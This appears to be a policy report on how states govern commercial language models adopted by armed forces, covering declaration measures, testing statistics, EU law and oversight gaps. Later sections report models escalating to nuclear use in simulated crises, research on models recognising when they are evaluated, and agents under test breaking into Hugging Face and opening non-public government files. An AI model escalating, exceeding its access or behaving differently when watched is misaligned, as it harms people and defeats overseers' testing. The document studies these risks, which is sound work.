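The ministry breaks measure F under the adoption reading, because its personnel cannot audit how the developer made the model. If only the military's own design work counts, the ministry meets F by keeping its instructions and test records. The ministry has no military AI capability in Goussac and Boulanin's narrower sense, which excludes logistics.

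Six months later, planners at a headquarters discover that the model will also answer questions, so at no extra cost they paste in reports about the enemy's fuel supplies and ask which depots to attack first. According to the literature Hickey draws on, people sometimes convert civilian technology to military use unintentionally, and the planners have done something similar within a single ministry. Firms also sell software for related purposes. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a defence contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised a platform for automatically generating targeting reports from openly available information.

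The planners have now broken measure H, because targeting is outside the written use, and measure I, because nobody tested the model for targeting. They have also broken C, because no senior official approved a high-consequence application. The training under G dealt with summaries, so it doesn't cover what staff are now doing, and the planners break E if they act on the answers without checking them. Measure J is harder to meet because the model is working as its developer built it, so a monitor that looks for malfunctions will find nothing. Someone would have to read the logs and notice that the questions have changed.

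The ministry has at least come close to breaching Measure B, because it has taken no steps to ensure that this use is lawful. Its normal procedures might not prompt it to do so. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". According to Goussac and Boulanin, the protocol leaves these terms undefined, so it is unclear when an AI capability is new and whether software that only gives advice counts. A ministry that reviews systems when it buys them would also miss this change, because it bought nothing.

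The ministry is responsible for these failures, and the Declaration identifies them well. The ministry can correct most of them without the developer's help. It can stop the planners from using the model, or it can define targeting advice as a separate use and give it the necessary tests, legal review, training and senior approval. The ministry would still not meet Measure F, and this would matter more than before because errors now have much more serious consequences. It knows no more about the model's training than it did when the model was summarising fuel reports.

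Suppose the ministry approves the new use after proper tests, and the developer then replaces the hosted model with a newer version. The new version writes shorter summaries that often omit the word "unconfirmed", and it recommends depots more confidently. The ministry breaks measure I if it keeps relying on its old test results. It can meet the measure by suspending the system and testing again, but it would have to do this every time the developer replaced the model. Measure G is harder to meet until staff learn how the new version behaves. The ministry still breaks measure F, now for a model with a different training history. It can still switch the system off under J, but it can return to the earlier version only if the developer still offers it. If the ministry had held its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude, that copy would not have been replaced until the ministry approved.

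### Are rules on use enough?

A defender of the Declaration could accept most of this analysis and still see no need for new measures. A model does no military harm unless someone uses it for military purposes. People get hurt when an officer acts on its output, and the state controls the officer, the orders and the weapons. Armies have long bought trucks and radios without inspecting all the manufacturer's records. A ministry that wants a developer's records can demand them in the contract.

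Many of the Declaration's measures fit a model the military did not build. A state can train its officers to question the model's answers and require a general's approval before any unit uses AI to choose targets. Lawyers can do much of a legal review without seeing the training data, because Article 36 concerns whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". They need to know what the force intends to do with the system and how reliably it performs that task. Goussac and Boulanin regard legal reviews as confidence-building measures between states as well as a way to comply with the law, so a state that reviews its licensed models carefully could also reassure others.

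Contracts can require more of suppliers than buyers often ask for. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, including test results, and who is responsible for particular failures. It can also require repeated assessments as the system changes and the documents needed for a legal review. They want states to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that suppliers know them before they start designing. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring. Buyers can also reduce their need to trust sellers by doing their own testing. In November 2025 Britain's defence ministry began a pilot of its AI Model Arena, a platform for testing models against the ministry's own benchmarks.

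The comparison with trucks is less convincing. Goussac and Boulanin explain that conventional hardware gives measurable, repeatable results when it is tested with the same inputs under the same conditions. Tests of a machine-learning system give only a partial picture of how it performs and fails. A truck's buyer can manage without the manufacturer's design files partly because testing the truck reveals so much. The manufacturer's records are more valuable to the buyer of a machine-learning system because testing it reveals less.

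A contract does not guarantee that the buyer will get those records. A large defence ministry may have the bargaining power to insist on them, but a small one that buys a few hundred licences probably does not. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that commercial sensitivities limit what suppliers disclose. If a developer refuses to provide the records, the ministry can go without the model or accept it and leave measure F unmet. The contract can require better records for the next model, but it can't change how the developer trained this one.

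Goussac and Boulanin suggest that states could rely on trusted third parties to audit the systems they buy. A developer might open its files to an independent evaluator that promised not to pass on the developer's secrets. This compromise would serve much of the purpose of measure F but not quite satisfy its wording, which assigns the audit to the state's "relevant defense personnel".

Wei and Shu would reduce the dependence itself. In their design, the state owns the software that assigns tasks, checks outputs and records decisions, and can replace the commercial models that work with it. Before adopting such a system, a ministry would ask whether its mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The design would help a great deal with measures H and J but little with F, because every replacement model would have its own undisclosed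 training history. It could also make testing more expensive, since the ministry would have to test each replacement before relying on it.

Contracts also do not solve the problem of abilities that nobody specified. Shoker and colleagues point out that some of these are discovered only through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful or unexpected behaviour. A developer can't share the results of a test it never thought to run. In the invented example, even if the licence had entitled the ministry to every test report the developer had, those reports might not have covered the choice of fuel depots to attack, because when the two sides signed the licence, neither expected anyone to ask the model that question.

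## Can a military test a general-purpose model well enough?

A ministry that can't see how a developer trained a model can still run the model and check its answers. Military rules have long called for such tests on weapons, and newer rules extend them to other software. The main difficulty is the number of trials needed. Testers must run tens of thousands to show that a failure is very rare, and the results apply only to the version they ran.

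### What the testing rules require

In paragraph 15 of REAIM's Pathways to Action, the endorsing states recommend building test requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement. They also recommend making certification proportionate to a system's risks and benefits, and tying each system to the "defined use cases" for which it has been tested. A licensed language model, for example, could be labelled "logistics summaries, version 4". Including procurement is useful because a ministry has the most influence over a developer before signing the licence. But paragraph 15 is about running tests, and the confidence-building items in paragraph 23 do not include sharing the results.

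The main US rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, is older and narrower. It applies to the officials who develop, buy and field autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If they later change the system, they must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. The results go to US officials, not to other governments.

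A language model that summarises intelligence is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover most of what armed forces do with such models. It might cover a model that picks out targets for an operator if the model is part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Testers would then have to examine the software that suggested the target as well as the missile.

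According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it again and ordered yearly reviews. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions. The deadline passed in early September, and as of early December no public record of a new version is readily available.

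Trump's memorandum also covers AI outside weapons. National security agencies must put the AI they adopt through testing and assurance. They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce that rule, their testers will at least know which version they have. Officials had until early October to submit standard test methods for review. The White House requires publication only "where appropriate", so other governments may never see the methods.

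The Pentagon has more detailed rules for using generative AI to write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and test it about as rigorously as code that people write. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security, and the team must record which models and versions it used. These rules are easier to follow than equivalent rules for a chat assistant would be, because a finished program stays the same even if the model that wrote it is replaced, so testers can take their time.

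Britain's rules have a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to staff who develop or use any system that includes AI, whatever its purpose. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. But officials call the document an "aiming point" in the cover note, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Officials also say the ministry needs assurance that commercial technology is safe and reliable.

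The British directive does not list which systems comply, because compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than on the job itself. This suits general-purpose models, since the same model might comply in one office and not in another. It also means foreign readers learn what British teams should do but not which systems have passed. The Ministry of Defence released its first assurance question sets and templates only internally.

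NATO members have more reason to share results with one another, since they may have to use each other's software in combat. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO set a goal of an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI. British officials argue in their cover note that responsible AI processes give allies more assurance about one another. None of this obliges NATO members to share information with Russia or China.

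### Faster adoption, fewer independent testers

While these rules were developing, the Pentagon told its officials to adopt new models faster. The "AI model parity" section of its January 2026 AI strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy as making this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

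The 30-day rule concerns what vendors can deliver. It does not require every headquarters to switch models on the thirtieth day, and testers could in principle hold a model back. But the AI office must also set measures of deployment speed for the strategy's leading projects and report them every month. An official who delays a release for more testing will worsen those figures, and may find it hard to show what the delay prevented.

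In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth defines responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully. His definition does not mention reliability, which Trump's June memorandum requires along with robustness, steerability and controllability.

The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers than it used to. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Congress created the office in the 1980s to assess new weapons independently of the people developing them. The armed services still run most tests themselves, but the cut left fewer people to check whether those tests were realistic.

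A recent reorganisation raises a similar concern about autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that one office will handle technology development and the accompanying tests, while a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who work close to users know what soldiers need, but the task force will be testing systems that it also has to deploy. The project's planners also want a purchasing process that emphasises "rapid testing and fielding".

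Trump's memorandum partly offsets these changes by providing for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* recommends independent evaluation as well, because a standard is worth little without a way to verify it.

### Why rare failures need so many trials

The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, "without failure, under given conditions". Testers can estimate this by running the model many times under those conditions and counting the failures.

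Suppose a model fails at a fixed rate p. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so testers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is p ≈ 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore supports a bound of about 1 in 100. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials if they see no failures, about 47,000 if they see one, and about 63,000 if they see two. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a ministry whose staff sent the model 50,000 requests a day would have about five failures a day.

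If the ministry has twelve uses for the model and wants the same bound for each, it needs 360,000 trials. If the developer releases a new version every month and the ministry repeats all the tests for each one, it needs 4.32 million trials a year.

Running a language model that often is fairly cheap, but checking the answers takes a lot of labour. If a person needs five minutes to compare a summary with the original report, 30,000 summaries take 2,500 hours. The full programme of 4.32 million trials would take 360,000 hours a year, the work of about 200 full-time staff. To finish all twelve uses within 30 days of a release, the ministry would have to do 1,000 hours of checking a day.

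A second model could do much of the grading, but it would miss some failures. If it missed half of them, the testers would need 60,000 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000. People would also have to check a sample of its work to estimate how many failures it missed.

### Assumptions that favour the testers

The calculation assumes that testers can agree on what counts as a failure. That is easy enough for a tool that reads serial numbers, but two experienced officers might disagree about whether a summary should have mentioned a damaged bridge.

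The trials must also be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 300 times, they have 30,000 prompts, but the number of independent trials is much closer to 100, because a model that handles one wording will often handle the others. Repeating the same question shows how much the answers vary, but not how the model would respond to a different question.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the trials represent the work the model will do. A ministry can test the model on last year's fuel reports, but it has no comparable records for a future war, when it may depend on the model most. Trump's memorandum separately defines robustness, which includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". Trials drawn from normal conditions do not measure this, however many there are.

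An average failure rate is also less informative when an enemy is trying to cause failures. Suppose hostile intelligence officers find a phrasing that makes the model leave out part of a document. They will use that phrasing every time, so a failure that occurred once in 10,000 ordinary documents could occur in every document that matters. Testers therefore need to attack the system deliberately as well as sample its ordinary work. They can't use the rule of three to work out how many attacks would be enough.

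The calculation also assumes that the testers know nothing about the model beforehand. Engineers testing a new truck axle need far fewer trials because they can use physics and their experience of older axles. A ministry could likewise give some weight to the developer's own tests or to results from an earlier version, but it would have to justify doing so, which is difficult when it doesn't know what the developer changed.

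### Ways to reduce the work

Setting different limits for different uses saves the most. In this invented example, a ministry sorts its twelve uses by how much harm a failure could do.

| Type of use | Failure rate to rule out | Trials per use | Number of uses | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as fuel summaries | 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Medium risk, such as intelligence summaries | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 |
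| High risk, such as advice on targets | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 |

The total falls from 360,000 trials per version to 41,400. If the ministry also updates the model for the high-risk use only twice a year, and the models for other uses every month, it needs 196,800 trials a year. That is less than 5% of the original annual total, and a well-funded ministry could manage it.

To test less, the ministry has to accept more frequent failures in the lower tiers. It also has to stop staff from using a tool tested for one tier on tasks that belong to another. When the planners in the earlier example started asking a logistics tool which fuel depots to attack, they would have been relying on 300 trials for a use that needed 30,000.

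Regression tests save work when a new version arrives. If the ministry has kept a large, representative set of cases, it can run the new model on them without collecting more. A simple program can check answers that are numbers or names, but long written answers still need a careful reader. The cases also lose value if they reach the developer, because a model trained on them may do well on the test without doing better at the job. Many regression suites are much smaller and consist mainly of past failures. They show whether old faults have returned, but they can't be used to bound the overall failure rate because their cases are not representative.

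Narrowing a model's use makes it easier to test on a representative sample, though the 3/n formula still gives the same number of trials. If a tool accepts only fuel reports in a fixed format, testers can plausibly collect examples of nearly everything it will receive. For an open chat window, nobody could say what a representative sample would be.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified, imaginary international conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imaginary US–China crisis and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to the wording of the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models that both studies tested.

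Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline in the scenario.

On every turn, each model had to assess the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then gave a public signal of its intentions and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. Neither side saw the other's choice for that turn before making its own. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The program described these actions in words and did not rank them. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident,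 and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
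| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but it is less clear whether it did so deliberately. In his main text, Payne attributes both cases to the accident rule, which raised already extreme actions to the maximum, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choices.

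The effect of deadlines matters most for testing. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in about one appearance in six and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won six of eight games. A tester who had run only scenarios without a deadline would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Running more of those scenarios would have made the tester more confident in that conclusion without revealing how the model behaves under a deadline.

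Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent. He acknowledges that his experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different plots. A follow-up could run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. Even so, the difference he found is large enough that a ministry should check for it before using any model under time pressure.

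The games are much weaker evidence of how often a model would fail in service. Claude never reached strategic nuclear war in 14 appearances, but the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it would is still about 19%. Even that figure assumes independent trials, but the appearances came from a few scenarios, and the two sides of a self-play game affected each other.

The scenarios also pushed the models towards risk. Payne calls them "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and game-like conditions for winning. One scenario contained a warning that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited those words as a reason to press its advantage. A model that follows instructions closely might escalate partly because it reads the scenario as an instruction to do so. No people played the same games, so the results don't show whether they would have been more careful.

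A fielded decision-support tool also does not normally act as a head of state, and the experiment does not estimate how often such a tool would recommend a nuclear strike. The experiment is more useful for finding a weakness than for measuring how common it is. A few games were enough to show that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the circumstances, and a ministry could then design a larger test for its own system.

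### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best models did so much more accurately than chance, though less accurately than people. Being able to tell the difference when asked doesn't mean that a model will act on it in a particular military test.

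If they did, the trials would no longer be representative, and running more of them would not help. After 30,000 trials without a failure on obviously invented cases, such as a crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta", a tester would have a good bound on the failure rate for such cases but not for real ones.

A ministry can reduce the problem by testing on real work. For example, it could run a new version alongside the old one on the day's requests and compare the answers before anyone relies on the new version. This also provides a representative sample of current work, with little extra effort beyond checking the answers. It doesn't solve the problem for wartime uses, because testers still have to invent the wartime scenarios.

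### Testing the model together with its user

Defence officials could object that these tests measure the wrong thing. An armed force uses a model through an interface, with trained staff and procedures for checking its answers. If an officer catches the model's mistake, the system as a whole has worked. On this view, testers should measure how often the whole system fails.

This is a good objection, and counting the officers' checks can greatly reduce the testing needed. If officers catch nine in ten of the model's errors, a model that fails once in 1,000 answers leads to about one uncaught error in 10,000. Testers would then need about 3,000 error-free trials of the model instead of 30,000, plus evidence that the officers catch nine errors in ten. They could show that with 95% confidence if the officers caught 29 out of 29 faulty answers, or 45 out of 46.

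The saving depends on two conditions that may not hold. Officers must catch errors as often in daily work as in the test, but people tend to look harder when they know mistakes have been planted. Officers must also keep checking when errors are rare, but with a good model, an officer may read hundreds of correct answers before meeting a wrong one and may have stopped checking by then. REAIM's Pathways, which states have endorsed, sensibly lists fatigue and training among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate, and a realistic test would have to include tired officers.

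The model's errors and the officers' errors must also be unrelated, and often they won't be. A summary that leaves out a damaged bridge may look right to an officer for the same reasons the model produced it. Payne found that a deadline changed how GPT-5.2 behaved, and a deadline also gives an officer less time to check. If the model makes more mistakes when the officer catches fewer, multiplying the two average rates will make the system look safer than it is.

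Testing the whole system replaces some fast trials with slow ones, because a computer can run a model thousands of times overnight, but an officer has to read each answer. A new version of the model can also change how officers respond, so an old measurement of how many errors they catch may no longer apply. A sensible ministry would test the model alone on many cases to find its weak points, then test officers with it on fewer cases that include those weak points.

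### What a state could truthfully report

A government could describe such a test usefully without exaggerating. It might say that in March its staff tested version 4 of a system for summarising logistics reports, using 3,000 reports from the previous year. The staff counted a summary as a failure if it left out a blocked road or gave the wrong quantity of fuel. They found no failures, so they are 95% confident that the failure rate for reports of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. The government could add that it will repeat the test before installing version 5.

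A foreign reader needs every detail in the statement. For example, the version number shows whether the test covers the model now in use, and the definition of a failure is needed to tell what the figure measures. The statement doesn't support broader claims, such as "our military AI is reliable" or "our system will not recommend escalation in a crisis". No feasible number of trials would justify the second claim, because nobody has a representative sample of future crises.

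Governments often have good reason to withhold such details. If a ministry discloses that its model fails more often on reports written in a particular language, an enemy can exploit that weakness. A ministry might therefore publish its test methods and keep the results secret, as Horowitz and Scharre suggested. A neighbouring country would at least learn whether the ministry retests each new version and whether the tests include tired officers and short deadlines.

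The neighbour usually can't check that the ministry followed those methods. With a commercial model, however, it may be able to buy access to the same product, which it could never do with a foreign missile. If the ministry publishes some of its test questions, researchers abroad can put them to the public version and compare the results. A large difference would not prove that the ministry had lied, because a military version may have different safeguards or additional training, but it would give the neighbour something specific to ask about.

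## What do measures limited to armed forces leave out?

A neighbouring state may not learn much more about a ministry's licensed model from civilian rules. The EU has placed duties on the firms that build general-purpose models, and the United Nations runs a forum on AI governance that companies attend, but the main civilian instruments exclude military use. The Political Declaration and the REAIM texts deal with AI that armed forces develop or adopt. A commercial model can move from one set of rules to the other without changing, and neither set covers everything that happens to it.

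### What the civilian instruments exclude

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems in so far as they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whether the user is an army or a company. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market, if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

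The exemption therefore depends on how people use a product. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, has used Google Photos and facial recognition software from the firm Corsight to help identify potential targets. If a European army did the same, the Act would not apply to that use, but Google Photos would not become exempt for everyone else. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes. This description is narrower than the Act, which also exempts the military use of systems designed for civilians.

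The exclusion in the original proposal was also narrower. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a briefing from a non-profit legal centre, quotes the proposal as excluding systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", with no mention of national security. Lawmakers explained the final exclusion in recital 24 of the Council of the EU text, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. They considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. That view is sensible for how soldiers should fight, but there is no treaty on military AI in general, and the voluntary measures that states have agreed on instead hardly address models before armed forces adopt them.

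The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) of its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

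The UN discusses military and non-military AI in separate meetings. Informal exchanges on military AI were held in Geneva in mid-June 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session there on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Dialogue is meant to strengthen AI governance, support development goals and close digital divides. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that negotiators had explicitly limited the draft to the non-military domain two months before the Assembly's decision.

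*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the July session as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. In his opening speech, the UN secretary-general again called for controls on autonomous weapons, but none of the four themes on the agenda was military. Companies could discuss the safety of their models there, but their sales to defence ministries were outside the mandate. By contrast, the Political Declaration's endorsers discuss military AI, but without the developers.

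A newer draft, a Russian text supporting the panel and the Dialogue, also covers only non-military uses of AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved it in November 2026. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian reports, such as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), give 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

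### One model, two kinds of customer

A developer keeps its duties under the EU AI Act even if it also sells its model to armed forces. The Act's military exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers "AI systems", a term lawmakers deliberately kept separate from "general-purpose AI models", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* shows. The Act applies to any firm that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. If a US developer sells the same model to European companies and a European army, the army's use is exempt, but the developer still has its duties.

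Recital 24 leads to the same result for finished products. The provider of a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but the armed forces that use it need not.

It is less certain whether the EU AI Act applies to a version of a model that a developer trains or adapts only for defence customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exempt such a version, because the article does not mention models. But the developer could argue that a version supplied to one ministry was never placed on the market. A government could add that its national security powers, which Article 2(3) also protects, include deciding how to obtain such a model. The Act does not apply if the developer supplies the version only outside the EU.

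The EU AI Act could help with a problem that the military measures leave open, which is that a neighbouring government may learn nothing from the ministry that licensed a model. Articles 53 and 55 require developers to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the content used for training and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks. The neighbouring government can read the published summary and learn something about how the developer made the model, but not whether soldiers use it for payroll or for targeting. The EU officials who enforce these duties have no authority to ask the soldiers how they use it.

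### Agencies and contractors

Measures limited to armed forces are most likely to leave out intelligence services. The Political Declaration covers intelligence work by armed forces, but many countries' main intelligence services are civilian. If a civilian service uses a language model to choose which foreign officials to watch, the Declaration does not clearly apply. The EU's AI rules exclude this work as national security, and the Council of Europe's convention lets governments exclude it too. A foreign government that discovers the surveillance will probably not care whether a civilian or military service carried it out.

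The AI Act covers police because it treats law enforcement as a civilian purpose. Many police systems count as high-risk under the Act and so face stricter duties, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties by 16 months. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, argues that public security, which the Act covers, is hard to distinguish from national security, which it excludes. A counter-terrorism unit might use one model for both on the same day. Few of these cases matter to other countries, but a civilian coast guard that uses AI to identify ships in disputed waters can alarm a rival as much as a navy can. A measure limited to armed forces may not apply to that coast guard.

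It is harder to tell which rules cover contractors. The AI Act's military exclusion applies to companies as well as armies, so a firm that builds a military system has no duties under the Act for that system. The system may count as a state's military AI capability under the Declaration, but that is clearest after the armed force takes delivery. Besliu gives two examples of projects that are still before that stage, both funded by the European Defence Fund. One, worth €18 million, involves the German firm Hensoldt and develops AI for military settings with little data. The other, worth €13.5 million and led by the Spanish firm Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Indra also sells IndraMind for both defence and civil infrastructure. No single EU institution tracks what happens to such systems after the funding ends.

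Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, told Besliu that military AI is not unregulated, because defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that he called "de facto mandatory". He is probably right that a defence ministry knows a good deal about what its contractors are building. But those standards protect the ministry as a buyer. They don't require the ministry or the contractor to share information with neighbouring countries, which is the purpose of a confidence-building measure.

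Most of the critics Besliu interviewed worried about military systems that later enter civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, argued that a check at that point comes too late for regulators to examine fully how a developer collected data and trained the model. A defence ministry that adopts a commercial model has a similar problem, because that model was also trained under someone else's rules.

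### Two incidents at a developer

Some events that could worry a foreign government happen at AI developers, with no armed force or contractor involved. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a large group of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026; Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Press accounts describe an earlier case, in June, when an OpenAI agent under test opened non-public files on an Australian government portal.

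Nobody appears to have mistaken either event for an attack by the United States. Hugging Face is a US-based company, and Australia is a close US ally. The danger of such a mistake is therefore an inference from what might have happened elsewhere.

Suppose the June agent had opened files on a Chinese or Iranian government portal. Investigators there would have traced the intrusion to a US company that had held an agreement with the Pentagon since 2025 and had announced another in February. They could reasonably have suspected US intelligence. If their government had called Washington, US officials might have truthfully denied knowing about the intrusion, but they would have said the same if they were lying. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible nine days after the attack began, and until then even the developer could not have given a correct explanation.

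None of the military measures would have required one. Under measure J of the Political Declaration, states should be able to detect unintended behaviour in military AI capabilities, but no military was using these agents. The crisis-communication item in REAIM's Pathways covers AI "applied in the military domain". The US–China channel for AI incidents did not yet exist.

Civilian law was not much better suited to the task. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Lawmakers presumably had planned trials in mind, such as testing a new product with volunteers. It is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the agents get out of the laboratory. The Council of Europe's convention is somewhat better because its research exclusion does not cover testing that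 could interfere with human rights, as unauthorised access to personal files might.

Governments already deal with hostile acts by private people. Criminals break into foreign networks from US territory every year, and diplomats have learned not to treat each intrusion as an act of state. That experience should help here, but investigators have more reason to connect a developer with the government if it supplies the Pentagon, which a criminal gang does not normally do. However, a developer can be contacted with questions and may keep records that could clear up the matter.

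### Telling civilian from military intent

A foreign government that can't find out who was behind an event might try to infer this from the technology itself. *The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey wrote while at OpenAI, examines how far this is possible with general-purpose models. It builds on the work of the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who describe dual-use technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell civilian use from military use, and integration is how widely and deeply both sectors have adopted the technology. Inspecting the civilian use of a highly integrated technology is more likely to reveal military weaknesses too, so states are reluctant to let inspectors in. Technologies that are highly integrated and hard to distinguish are the most difficult to monitor, and Hickey argues that general-purpose models are usually both.

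He looks for clues in a model's inputs, capabilities, uses and deployment. To see how much each reveals, suppose a developer sells a model to the public and installs a copy with the same weights on its government's classified network. Analysts in a rival country want to know whether that government is preparing for a conflict.

The inputs are data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey considers computing power the most promising for telling civilian from military uses, but the same computers that run climate models can run military simulations. In this example, the analysts can see a large data centre in satellite photographs, but they can't find a separate military training run because there wasn't one. If the ministry later fine-tunes its copy on old intelligence reports, the analysts may never notice, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training.

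The model's capabilities are easier to study, since the analysts can buy a subscription. If the public version plans delivery routes well, the classified copy can probably plan supply convoys. But every customer has the same capability, so the analysts can't infer from it what this customer wants. Hickey argues that a model is harder to classify the more general it is and the more knowledge it contains about particular fields. The analysts also can't be sure what the military copy can do after fine-tuning, or without the public version's safeguards.

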